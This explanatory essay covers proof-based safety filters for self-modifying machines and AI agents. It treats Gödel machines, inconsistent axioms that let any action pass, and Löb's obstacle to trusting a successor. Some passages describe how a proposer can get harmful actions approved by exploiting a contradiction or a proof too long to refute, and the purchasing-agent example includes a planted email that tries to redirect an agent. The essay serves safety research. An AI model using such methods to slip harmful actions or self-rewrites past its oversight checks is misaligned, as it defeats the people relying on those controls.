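# Safety Proofs in Self-Modifying Machines, and What Happens When the Reasoning Behind Them Is Wrong

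## What a proof-based action filter is and what its safety rests on

A proof-based action filter is a rule that lets a machine carry out a proposed action only if a formal proof shows that the action is safe. It is especially appealing for machines that can rewrite their own programs, because one bad rewrite could remove the safeguards that would have caught the next. A proof covers every case its statement describes, including those nobody has tested, and a fairly simple program can check it line by line.

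The filter has a proposer, a proof checker and a fallback action. The proposer suggests an action, a, and supplies a proof of its safety sentence, Safe(a), the formal statement that must hold before the machine may do a. If the proof checker finds that every step of the proof follows the rules, the machine does a. If a step fails, or the proposer offers nothing, the machine takes the fallback action, which its designers chose in advance and which may be to do nothing. Nobody has to trust the proposer, which can be a neural network that no one understands or even a hostile program, because the machine does not act on a suggestion without a valid proof. However, the filter also rejects safe actions when the proposer fails to find a proof for them.

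### A small theory, and how it can go wrong

Suppose a machine fills a 100-litre water tank and may propose to add any amount. Its theory, T, consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference, which yield new statements from old ones. T contains ordinary arithmetic and two axioms about the tank: the level is now 60 litres, and adding n litres raises the level by n litres. Safe(a) is the statement that the level after action a is at most 100 litres.

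A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The proof that adding 30 litres is safe takes four lines:

1. The level is 60 litres (axiom).
2. Adding 30 litres raises the level by 30 litres (axiom, with n = 30).
3. The level afterwards is 60 + 30 = 90 litres (lines 1 and 2, arithmetic).
4. 90 is at most 100, so Safe(add 30).

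The checker needs no knowledge of water. It compares each line with the axioms and rules, and that is all.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose an engineer fits a second gauge and adds its reading of 80 litres as another axiom. T now proves that the level is 60 and also that it is not 60, so T is inconsistent. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, a rule known as explosion, so T also proves Safe(add 500).

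A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Suppose the tank has only the first gauge again, and that gauge is stuck at 60 while the tank holds 80. T is consistent, because it contains a single statement about the level and no contradictions. But it also proves Safe(add 30), and the tank overflows. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but the stuck gauge shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. A filter needs its theory to be sound, at least for its safety sentences.

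### A filter on an AI agent's purchases

Filters of this kind can check the actions of present-day AI agents, which are programs that use language models to make bookings and payments through software tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a filter that requires every tool call to carry a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematics. A program called the Airlock forms the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The design builds on proof-carrying code, which Necula proposed in 1997, where a program arrives with a proof of its own safety and the recipient checks the proof before running it.

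In the worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros including fees, lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement the agent must prove is false and the Airlock accepts no proof of it. The agent requests a rating, receives a 5, requests it again, and receives the same recorded 5. The Airlock then allows a 900-euro booking at a hotel rated 8. Later the agent receives a planted email with instructions to send the passport to an outside address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the call. The Airlock blocks both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the planted email.

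The statement behind each check is short. Write C(s) for "state s respects the contract", and D(i, s, s′) for "by the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in state s can pass through or end in state s′". The agent must prove

∀s′: D(i, s, s′) → C(s′)

for every starting state s that respects the contract and that the agent cannot rule out from what it sees. It must also prove that the model admits at least one such s′. Without this second requirement a call that the model does not cover would pass for an empty reason: where a model lists no outcomes at all, it is trivially true that every listed outcome is safe.

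Ciliberto and colleagues contrast a proof-based filter with a fixed list of permissions, whose author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Under their scheme, a total budget needs no separate limit on each payment. The agent chooses the amounts and the order, and proves each time that total spending will stay within the budget. Finding such a proof may take a long search, but checking it takes little computation, so the untrusted agent does most of the work.

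Doing nothing can also be a poor fallback. After a rejection, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message, but hotels still cancel and deadlines still approach. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock therefore runs its own control step, which can wait, take corrective action, or close the contract and refund the money it holds.

### When the action is a rewrite

The travel agent cannot change the Airlock, because it can act only through the tools listed in the contract. A self-modifying machine's filter has no such protection. The machine can overwrite the file that holds its own program as it would any other file, so a rewrite is another action a with its own Safe(a), and it may change the filter's code.

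In a thought experiment from an online forum, a robot arm bakes cakes inside a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A "puppy safety module" vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. It also vetoes plans whose effects it cannot predict well, so the arm may not throw tools at the walls, where they might bounce. To rule out ordinary bugs, the story has the goddess Athena debug the module and check the compilers, operating system and hardware. The puppy looks safe, but the cakes are mediocre, so somebody suggests letting the planner edit a copy of the machine's code and swap it in for the running program. The module must approve each edit, but with its approval the planner may change anything, including by weakening, bypassing or deleting the module.

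The module predicts what a plan will do, whereas a proof-based filter would require a proof, but both face the same difficulty. To check a plan to whisk some eggs, the module has to predict where the whisk will go in the next minute, while to check an edit, it has to predict what the edited program will do with the arm for as long as that program runs. A module that checked only immediate effects would approve its own deletion, because writing a file doesn't involve pressing any button.

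Some edits are still easy to judge. The forum's example is replacing bubble sort with merge sort, a much faster way to sort long lists. Both return the same list, so a proof of that, with some care about timing, shows that the new program moves the arm as the old one did. A better planner is harder to judge, because it is meant to choose movements that the old planner would not have chosen, and nobody can check them all in advance. The natural argument for its safety is that the new program still contains a safety module, which will veto dangerous movements when they come up. That argument requires the machine to trust its successor's reasoning, and Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove regarding its own proofs, blocks the most direct way of making it formal. One reply on the forum was that a module designed without self-modification in mind would leave the machine safe but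 unable to improve itself effectively, which seems right for a strict module.

Athena inspected the code as it was on the day she came. After the first approved edit, the machine runs code she never saw, and the puppy's safety depends on how good the approval was.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out a full theoretical design for a machine that rewrites itself only on the basis of a proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring formulas inspired it. The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, deals with the environment. A proof searcher looks for a program, called *switchprog*, and a proof that running it now has higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Utility is typically the expected sum of the machine's future rewards. Once the searcher finds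 both, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

For such proofs to exist, the theory's axioms must describe how the hardware changes state from one cycle to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory, which include the program itself. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions that print its own text.

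This design has almost no separate checker, because the searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which append an axiom or apply a rule to earlier lines, so it cannot add an invalid step. One of these instructions turns the current contents of a stretch of memory into a theorem, because the machine has just observed them. Schmidhuber warns that memory that changes while the machine is reading it could introduce contradictory theorems, so a preliminary check has to exclude such cases.

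The statement the searcher must prove, the target theorem, compares two settings of a single bit, the *switchbit*, at a time t₁ slightly in the future, which leaves time for the checking itself:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Setting the bit to 1 hands control to *switchprog*, and setting it to 0 lets the machine carry on as before. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This version is close to a safety sentence, with "carry on as before" as the fallback. However, the machine needs a proof only for rewrites, not for the problem solver's everyday outputs.

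If the machine carries on as before, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side already counts every better rewrite it might find later. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. He responds similarly to the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. The machine may therefore alter its axioms, or replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old. It may even stop proving things, for instance where reward comes from repeating one simple act as fast as possible. Schmidhuber's later survey, *2006* (2007), explicitly extends the claim of optimality to "those rewrites that destroy the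 proof searcher".

The optimality theorem assumes that the formal system is consistent. For "optimal" to mean optimal in the world, the axioms must also be true, as the stuck gauge shows. A Gödel machine with a false but consistent axiom about its environment could prove that a ruinous rewrite is useful, and would then carry it out.

### The suggester-verifier design

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley reduced the idea to a model small enough to reason about in a few lines. Their machine makes one observation, o, and takes one action, a. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking a after observing o, and contains essentially everything the machine assumes about its environment. The machine never has to calculate EU and needs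 only a definition of it in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it.

The proposer in this model is the "suggester". It receives o and returns either an error or an action a together with a proof, in some theory T, of the sentence

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback)

where "fallback" stands for the default action that the designers have assigned to o. T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the machine does a. In every other case it takes the default action.

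An action in this model includes both what the machine does outwardly and the internal state in which it ends up. Rewriting its code, leaving the code alone and moving an arm are therefore formally the same kind of choice. The expected utility of a rewrite is the average, over the possible next observations, of how well the successor's own choices turn out. A further term covers the possibility that the machine stops working as a unit that observes and acts. In the proof, the successor is part of the environment. Fallenstein and Soares show that the Gödel machine is nearly a special case of this model, in which the fallback policy is to remain a machine of the same kind.

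The argument that such a machine never does worse than its fallback doesn't depend on the suggester's intelligence or motives. After observing o, the machine takes either the default action or some other action a. If it takes the default action, it does the same thing as the fallback and so does exactly as well. If it takes a, the checker has accepted a proof of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback). A correct checker accepts only valid proofs, so T proves the inequality. If what T proves is true, a is at least as good as the fallback.

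"Never does worse" means only that an approved action has at least as much expected utility as the default, so the action can still turn out badly through bad luck. Fallenstein and Soares have "do nothing" in mind as the default, which they describe as "at least unlikely to destroy the world", and they leave it to the suggester to propose something useful. But doing nothing is a bad default for a machine that is steering a car, and a guarantee of doing no worse than that is worth little.

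### The premises

The argument holds for a real machine only if four things are true of it:

1. The theory proves only true safety sentences.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The safety sentence and the world model, the formal description of the environment that the proofs refer to, fit reality.
4. The code that runs is the code that the proofs were about.

The first two are explicit in the argument. The third is needed once we read EU or Safe(a) as a statement about the world, and the fourth once the design runs on a physical computer. The machine's trusted base is everything that must be correct for all four to hold: the axioms, checker, compiler, hardware, specification (the formal statement of what the machine must do or avoid) and world model.

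The first and third premises can overlap. In the tank machine and the Gödel machine, facts about the environment are axioms of the theory, so a stuck gauge makes the theory unsound. Fallenstein and Soares separate the two premises by putting the environment into the definition of EU and using T only for pure mathematics. T can then be sound even when EU describes the environment incorrectly.

Recent systems come with similar lists of what must be trusted. For the travel contract, Ciliberto and colleagues list a small proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world, and they write that "a wrong model could invalidate safety in practice". They also accept that enforcement cannot fix a contract that says the wrong thing. For example, the hotel clause requires a recorded rating of at least 7, which comes from a procedure the parties fix when they sign, such as a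 particular language model with a particular prompt. If that model overrates hotels with flattering photographs, the family can get a bad hotel even though every proof is valid. For the fourth premise, they rely on remote attestation, in which a computer supplies evidence of exactly which software it is running, so that both parties can verify the Airlock before they sign.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) divides trust in much the same way for a system that checks a language model's factual claims instead of its actions. The untrusted language model makes proposals, Lean's kernel (the small trusted core of its checker) checks them, and a fixed body of domain assumptions is trusted. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), the certificates for an agent's actions use no special axioms, so the kernel can confirm each step by computation alone. This doesn't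 settle whether the conditions that people wrote into the proof, such as "the path is in the sandbox" or "the file is more than 30 days old", are the right ones for a safe deletion.

Any one of the premises can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the gauge correctly reads 60.9 litres, but an engineer has added a false rule to the theory's arithmetic that the whole litres in a sum equal the sum of the whole litres in its parts. T then proves that adding 39.9 litres gives 99 litres and a fraction, but the true total is 100.8 and the tank overflows. In a second case, a fault in the checker lets it accept a proof with a line missing. In a third, Safe(a) covers the water level but not the open drain that is flooding the cellar. In a fourth, a compiler error makes the pump deliver 300 litres where the program specifies 30. A better checker helps only in the second case. In a machine that rewrites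 itself, a rewrite can also replace the theory, the checker, the safety sentence or the compiler, so a premise that held for the first version may no longer hold for the second.

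## How one contradiction lets every action through

An inconsistent theory proves every safety sentence, including those of plainly harmful actions. The derivation takes four lines. Let P be a statement that T proves together with its negation, and let a be any action at all:

1. P
2. not P
3. P or Safe(a) (from line 1)
4. Safe(a) (from lines 2 and 3)

An "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true, so line 3 follows from line 1 whatever Safe(a) means. Line 4 follows by elimination, just as someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or on the desk, and doesn't find them in the coat, can conclude that they are on the desk. The argument works even if P has nothing to do with a.

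William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), though it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. It fits the usual account of validity, on which an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so any argument from them is valid, whatever its conclusion.

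### A pool controller with one wrong axiom

Suppose a controller looks after a public swimming pool. It runs the pumps and adds chlorine, and Safe(a) means that the water is still fit to swim in after action a. Its knowledge base holds several hundred axioms, which serve as the filter's theory T. One of them is wrong, because an engineer who meant to write that pump 4 runs on Tuesdays typed "pump 3". The pool can take at most 2 kg of chlorine a day. The proposer suggests adding 50 kg and supplies this proof:

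1. Pump 3 runs on Tuesdays (axiom, mistaken).
2. Pump 3 is a backup pump (axiom).
3. Tuesday is a weekday (axiom).
4. No backup pump runs on a weekday (axiom).
5. Pump 3 does not run on Tuesdays (lines 2, 3 and 4).
6. Pump 3 runs on Tuesdays, or Safe(add 50 kg) (line 1).
7. Safe(add 50 kg) (lines 5 and 6).

Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a valid rule, so the checker accepts the proof and the machine tips 50 kg of chlorine into the pool. The proposer can get a different action approved by changing only the last two lines. An engineer who later checked the axioms about chlorine would find them all correct.

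The wrong axiom does this much damage only because it conflicts with other axioms. If the knowledge base did not record that pump 3 is a backup pump, T would contain a false statement about one pump's timetable, but the filter would still reject the chlorine.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses a 2013 design by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. One available action is to build the next agent. If the next agent's theory is inconsistent, that agent can prove that any action achieves the goal, including actions that do not. Each agent therefore has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent before building it, but a consistent theory of the usual strength cannot prove even its own consistency. A fault in the proof checker can also let every action through when the theory is consistent.

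### How a contradiction stays hidden

The pool controller could run for years before anyone noticed the mistake. Proofs about chlorine normally use the axioms about chlorine, which are fine, so each day's dose gets a correct proof and the log looks normal. The same is true of much larger collections of axioms, such as SUMO, a general-purpose knowledge base that researchers use to test automated provers. *Properties and Extensions of Alternating Path Relevance* (2019) quotes a description of SUMO problems as having many axioms, of which a typical proof needs only a few. A contradiction between two axioms therefore shows up only when a proof happens to use both.

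According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contradictions are common in stored information because people make mistakes entering data and databases combine several sources. Programmers have techniques for removing them, but none guarantees a consistent result, and no general algorithm can determine whether a set of axioms contains a contradiction.

Careful logicians have also published inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* in 1893, as part of a project to base arithmetic on logic. His fifth basic law held that two concepts have the same extension (roughly, the class of things that fall under a concept) exactly when the same things fall under both. Less obviously, the law implies that every concept has a class. Nine years later, on 16 June 1902, while the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about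 the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If that class is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If it is not a member, it meets the condition, so it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* recounts that Frege accepted that his fifth law was false and hurriedly wrote an appendix about the discovery.

The logician Alonzo Church had a similar experience twice with one system. *The Logic of Curry and Church* (Seldin, 2008) describes how Church published a new foundation for mathematics in 1932, in which he hoped to avoid Russell's paradox by restricting the law that every statement is either true or false. He soon found that his axioms contradicted each other, and he published a repaired version in 1933. His student Stephen Kleene derived the elementary theory of whole numbers in the repaired system for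 his dissertation. In late 1934, Kleene and Barkley Rosser, another of Church's students, proved that this system was inconsistent too by reconstructing Richard's paradox, an old puzzle about numbers that a finite phrase can define. Kleene had derived a good deal of sensible arithmetic, and nothing in it showed that the system also proved 0 = 1.

An early version of one of the type theories behind modern proof assistants also contained a contradiction. In *An intuitionistic theory of types*, Martin-Löf reports that the first version of his theory had a type of all types, which included itself, and that Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. Martin-Löf replaced it with a universe of "small" types that does not contain itself, a change he called drastic.

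In each of these cases, the contradiction came from a construction that refers to itself or to everything at once, which ordinary theorems rarely need. This is a mild concern for self-modifying machines, because their theories have to describe their own programs and proofs. But mathematicians have worked with Peano arithmetic and ZFC for about a century and found no contradiction in either, so a designer who uses one of them for the mathematics takes only a small risk. The larger risk is in the axioms about pumps, sensors and the machine's own code, which are new, numerous and seldom studied by anyone outside the project.

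### How long a bad proof has to be

A filter can check only proofs of limited length, which gives some protection. Let c be the number of lines in the shortest valid proof that contains both a statement and its negation. In the pool controller, c is 5. Adding the two lines of the explosion argument proves Safe(a) for any action a, so every safety sentence has a proof of at most c + 2 lines. Those two lines contain the safety sentence, so they get longer when the action takes longer to describe.

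There is also a lower bound for actions whose danger T can prove honestly. The controller can refute Safe(add 50 kg) in three lines: more than 2 kg a day is unsafe, 50 is more than 2, so adding 50 kg is unsafe. Suppose in general that T refutes Safe(a) in n lines and proves it in m lines. Writing one proof after the other gives m + n lines that contain both Safe(a) and its negation. No such list can be shorter than c lines, so

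c − n ≤ m

and the shortest proof of Safe(a) has between c − n and c + 2 lines. If the shortest contradiction takes a million lines and the honest refutation takes twenty, a bad proof needs at least 999,980 lines, and 1,000,002 are always enough. A filter that accepts at most 10,000 lines would reject the action, while one that accepts two million would let everything through.

But nobody knows c. Showing that it is greater than 10,000 would require ruling out every contradiction with a proof of 10,000 lines or fewer. If each line of a proof had only ten possible continuations, there would be 10 to the power of 10,000 proofs to examine. A proof that the theory is consistent would make the search unnecessary, but it would rely on axioms of its own.

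Adding an axiom may lower c sharply but can never raise it, because the old proofs stay valid and new ones become possible. A Gödel machine adds axioms all the time, because it turns readings of its own memory into theorems. If the machine also keeps a library of proved theorems that later proofs can cite in a single line, it has to find the contradiction only once. After that, P and its negation are both in the library, and a proof for any action needs only four lines.

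### Why a harder search is more likely to find it

How soon a contradiction matters depends partly on how the proposer searches. Suppose the pool's proposer scores higher the faster it clears algae. One version looks for a dose that works reasonably well, finds a short proof that 1.5 kg is safe, and stops. Another looks for the highest-scoring action that the filter will accept. It soon finds a proof for 2 kg, the highest safe dose, and keeps searching for proofs for larger doses. If T is sound, no such proof exists. If T is inconsistent, the contradiction gives every larger dose a proof of at most c + 2 lines, and a long enough search will find one. If that proof is for 50 kg, the proposer submits it, because 50 kg scores higher than 2 kg.

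This can happen even if the proposer isn't hostile and can't tell a bad proof from a good one. A common method of automated proof makes the accident easier. The prover adds the negation of what it wants to prove to the axioms and looks for a contradiction anywhere. When it finds one, it concludes that the negation is false. With the pool's knowledge base, a prover that assumes "50 kg is unsafe" may find the conflict over pump 3 and report that it has proved 50 kg safe. A proposer that learns from experience and is rewarded for accepted, high-scoring actions will tend to repeat whatever worked.

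This argument about search is theoretical, and it has limits. A proposer that uses only axioms mentioning chlorine would never reach the pumps, however long it searched. If c is enormous, a harder search makes no practical difference. If safe actions happen to score highest, there is no reason to look beyond them. But designers usually want a strong proposer, and they install a filter because they expect some high-scoring actions to be unsafe.

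### A consistent theory can still approve harm

A theory can be free of contradictions and still be unsound, as the stuck gauge showed. A standard example in logic is PA*, which adds one axiom to Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. The added axiom is that PA is inconsistent, meaning that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms.

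If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the added axiom is false, but PA* is still consistent. A contradiction in PA* would give a proof within PA that the added axiom is false, and so that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. PA* can be wrong without contradicting itself because it proves only that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. For each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, it proves that the number does not code such a proof.

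Suppose the safety sentences are about a program that simulates the pool and its controller, so that they are statements of arithmetic. If a sentence of the form "the water never gets hotter than 40 degrees" is false, the simulated water passes 40 degrees at some definite step. The program's run up to that step gives a proof in PA that the sentence is false. PA* includes PA, so it also proves the sentence false, and since PA* is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence true as well. PA* therefore proves no false sentence of this form, and no false sentence about what happens within a fixed number of steps.

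Safety sentences about what eventually happens are different, because PA* can prove false ones. Suppose an action counts as safe if the heater is eventually switched off again. The proposer offers a program that switches the heater on, checks the numbers one by one, and switches the heater off when it finds the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. PA* proves that the heater will go off, but in fact the heater stays on forever. The same trick works for safety sentences about an eventual repair, refund or reply to an alarm.

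PA* also proves, for every action a, that PA proves Safe(a). This follows from the added axiom, because PA* can carry out the explosion argument inside PA. PA* need not prove Safe(a) itself, and it does not for the 50 kg dose. A filter that required a proof of Safe(a) would therefore reject the dose, but one that also accepted a proof that PA proves Safe(a) would let every action through, even though PA* is consistent.

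The protection for "never" sentences applies only to statements that a calculation can refute. It would not have helped with the stuck gauge, because the false axiom was about a physical tank, and no calculation within the theory could have shown that it was false.

### Looking for a refutation as well

Before it added the chlorine, the pool controller could prove that 50 kg was unsafe. An obvious repair is a second rule that blocks an action if the machine finds a proof of the negation of Safe(a), even when it already has a proof of Safe(a). The rule works here because the machine finds the three-line refutation at once. Finding both proofs would also show that T is inconsistent. The machine should then stop relying on the filter, since every other proof it has accepted is in doubt.

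The search for a refutation needs a limit, however. If T is sound and the action is safe, no refutation exists, and a machine that searched without limit would never act. If T is inconsistent, the same two extra lines prove the negation of Safe(a) for every a. An unlimited search would then eventually block everything, including the ordinary daily dose, and leave the machine with its fallback action. Relying on the fallback for an afternoon may be fine for a pool, but it is much less suitable for a car on a motorway.

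If the search for refutations is limited, the rule catches only dangers that are easy to prove. The proposer may spend a month finding one contradiction, then use it to justify an action that takes millions of steps to refute. The filter checks the supplied proof in a second, runs out of time looking for a refutation, and approves the action. A proposer that tries many harmful actions will tend to end up with one that is hard to refute, because the rule removes the others.

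Checking the supplied proof for a statement and its negation takes less computation, and it would catch the pump proof, which has both in lines 1 and 5. But a proof can use a contradiction even if none of its lines negates another. For example, the two gauge readings in the water tank imply that 60 = 80. Subtracting 60 gives 0 = 20, multiplying by 23 gives 0 = 460, and adding 100 gives 100 = 560. Adding 500 litres raises the level from 60 to 560, which "equals" 100, so the action counts as safe.

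### Testing whether the premises can all be true

A more reliable test is whether all the axioms a proof uses could be true together. A proof by explosion has to use axioms that contradict each other, so a proof that passes this test cannot be one, whatever else the knowledge base contains.

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to language models that write their own premises. The model turns a problem stated in English into formal conditions and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make all the conditions true. A claim counts as proved only if Z3 finds that the premises can all be true together, and that they cannot all be true if the claim is false. If the premises already conflict, the case is labelled "inconsistent context" and the claim gets no support. A timeout or an answer of "unknown" gives no verdict. The premises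 must be checked on their own because a model can introduce contradictory assumptions by mistake. Contradictory premises conflict with the negation of every claim, so without this check any claim would count as proved.

The test would immediately reject the pool controller's four pump axioms. It works well there because the controller deals with a handful of pumps and seven days, so Z3 has few possibilities to check. General arithmetic is much harder, and a solver will often return "unknown". The designers must then either block such actions, which may leave the machine unable to do much, or allow them untested.

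Hibbard suggests a more general solution: giving the machine a theory about a finite world. He argues that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so every statement about a machine and its surroundings is about finitely many things. In principle, a table could list every fact about them. Each statement would then be either true or false, never both, so a theory taken from the table would be consistent. Hibbard estimates that the universe has up to 2 to the power of 10^124 possible states, which makes the table far too large to write down, so equations and procedures must replace it. He accepts that someone must check that these are correct, as with any algorithm.

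The pool controller shows why that check matters. Its world is tiny, but its engineers typed in the axioms by hand instead of deriving them from a table, and no possible table makes all four pump axioms true. A finite world guarantees consistency only for axioms that describe some possible state of that world, so engineers still have to check whether theirs do.

### Logics without explosion

Another approach keeps the contradiction but changes the rules of inference so that a contradiction does not imply every statement. Logics with this property are called paraconsistent. People seem to reason this way already. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbit without giving off energy, but the theory also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons do give off energy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody used this contradiction to infer every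 possible claim about how electrons behave.

One of the simplest paraconsistent logics, LP, allows a statement to be true, false, or both. An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is true or both whenever each premise is. Suppose "pump 3 runs on Tuesdays" is both, and Safe(add 50 kg) is only false. Then the negation of the pump statement is also both, and so is "Pump 3 runs on Tuesdays, or Safe(add 50 kg)". The last step of the explosion argument infers Safe(add 50 kg) from these two statements. LP rejects this step because the premises are both true and false, while the conclusion is only false.

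LP also rules out some ordinary reasoning. In its simplest version, modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", is invalid for the same reason, because when P is both true and false and Q is only false, "if P then Q" is both true and false. Most legitimate safety proofs use this step constantly, so a filter based on plain LP would reject many safe actions. Logicians have designed other kinds of "if" that restore the step. The filter's rules for arithmetic matter too, since a logic that drops the "or" argument but keeps the usual rules for equations still accepts the proof that 560 litres equals 100.

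Other paraconsistent systems stay closer to classical logic, and each creates a different problem for a filter. In 1970, Rescher and Manor proposed splitting contradictory premises into the largest possible consistent sets and accepting whatever follows from at least one of them. For the tank with two gauges, one set puts the level at 60 litres and the other at 80. Adding 30 litres is safe according to the first set, so the filter allows it, and the tank overflows if it really holds 80. A cautious designer could require a proof from every set, which would block adding 30 litres but still allow 10. But finding all the sets requires testing many combinations of axioms for consistency.

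Adaptive logics apply the classical rules until a contradiction appears, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on the statements involved. This suits a scientist or a database, which can correct an earlier answer, but withdrawing Safe(add 50 kg) does not remove chlorine already added to the pool. In the logics of formal inconsistency, statements can be marked as consistent, and explosion applies only to contradictions in marked statements. This keeps classical reasoning available where it is needed, but somebody has to decide which statements to mark, and marking the one about pump 3 would bring the original problem back.

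A paraconsistent filter does protect the rest of the machine's knowledge, so a typing error about a pump no longer determines how much chlorine goes into the water. It cannot help when the error is in an axiom that the safety proof properly uses. Suppose the engineer had got the pumps right but had entered the daily limit for chlorine as 200 kg instead of 2.00 kg. The knowledge base would then contain no contradiction, and any logic able to prove that 1 kg is safe could prove in the same way that 50 kg is safe.

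## Why a machine cannot certify its own reasoning from within

A filter built on an inconsistent theory approves everything, so its designers would like a proof that the theory is consistent. It would be convenient if the machine, which already has a proof searcher and a checker, could supply this proof for both its current theory and its successor's. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent theory of the usual strength can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb extended the result from consistency to every other statement, including safety sentences.

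### The two theorems and their conditions

Both theorems concern what a theory T can prove about its own proofs. The notation □S means "T proves S", or more exactly, the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of S in T. "T is consistent" is then written as "not □(0 = 1)".

The theorems apply if a program can recognise T's axioms, if T contains enough arithmetic to build sentences that refer to themselves, and if □ meets three conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, traces the conditions to a 1939 book by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, which Löb later streamlined:

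- D1: if T proves S, then T proves □S.
- D2: T proves "if □(if S then U), then if □S then □U".
- D3: T proves "if □S, then □□S".

D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, which T can carry out. D2 holds because joining a proof of "if S then U" to a proof of S and adding U as the last line gives a proof of U. D3 requires T to prove D1 about itself, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work. PA and ZFC meet all three conditions.

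Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove "not □(0 = 1)". Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if □S then S", then T proves S.

Löb's theorem says that T proves "If T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S. In that case the conditional follows trivially, because S holds whether or not the "if" part does. This is the more surprising of the two theorems, because it seems that anyone who uses T should accept the conditional for every S, whether or not a proof of S exists.

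### How the proof of Löb's theorem works

Löb's proof resembles an old joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is the original sentence, so we have proved it true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Logicians call this Curry's paradox.

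T escapes the paradox itself because arithmetic cannot define "true". It can define "provable", though, and the same argument then needs one extra assumption, that T proves "if □S then S". Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if □L then S". Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences supplies one for any S. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T:

1. If L, then (if □L then S). (From the choice of L.)
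2. □(if L, then (if □L then S)). (Line 1 and D1.)
3. If □L, then □(if □L then S). (Line 2 and D2.)
4. If □L, then (if □□L then □S). (Line 3 and D2.)
5. If □L, then □□L. (D3.)
6. If □L, then □S. (Lines 4 and 5.)
7. If □S, then S. (The assumption.)
8. If □L, then S. (Lines 6 and 7.)
9. L. (Line 8 and the choice of L.)
10. □L. (Line 9 and D1.)
11. S. (Lines 8 and 10.)

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any S, such as "adding 500 litres to the tank is safe". The assumption enters at line 7, and four lines later T has proved S without using any facts about what S describes.

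Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take S to be 0 = 1. Suppose T proves its own consistency, "not □(0 = 1)". Then T also proves "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

### Approving a successor that uses the same theory

Suppose the tank controller is to replace its program with a faster one that has the same theory, safety sentence and kind of checker. The controller can prove from the new code that its successor will add water only after the checker has accepted a proof of Safe(a) in T. But it must prove that the successor will add water only when doing so is safe. To infer this, it needs "if □Safe(a), then Safe(a)" for every action a that the successor might take.

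By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved it for all actions, T would prove that adding 500 litres is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

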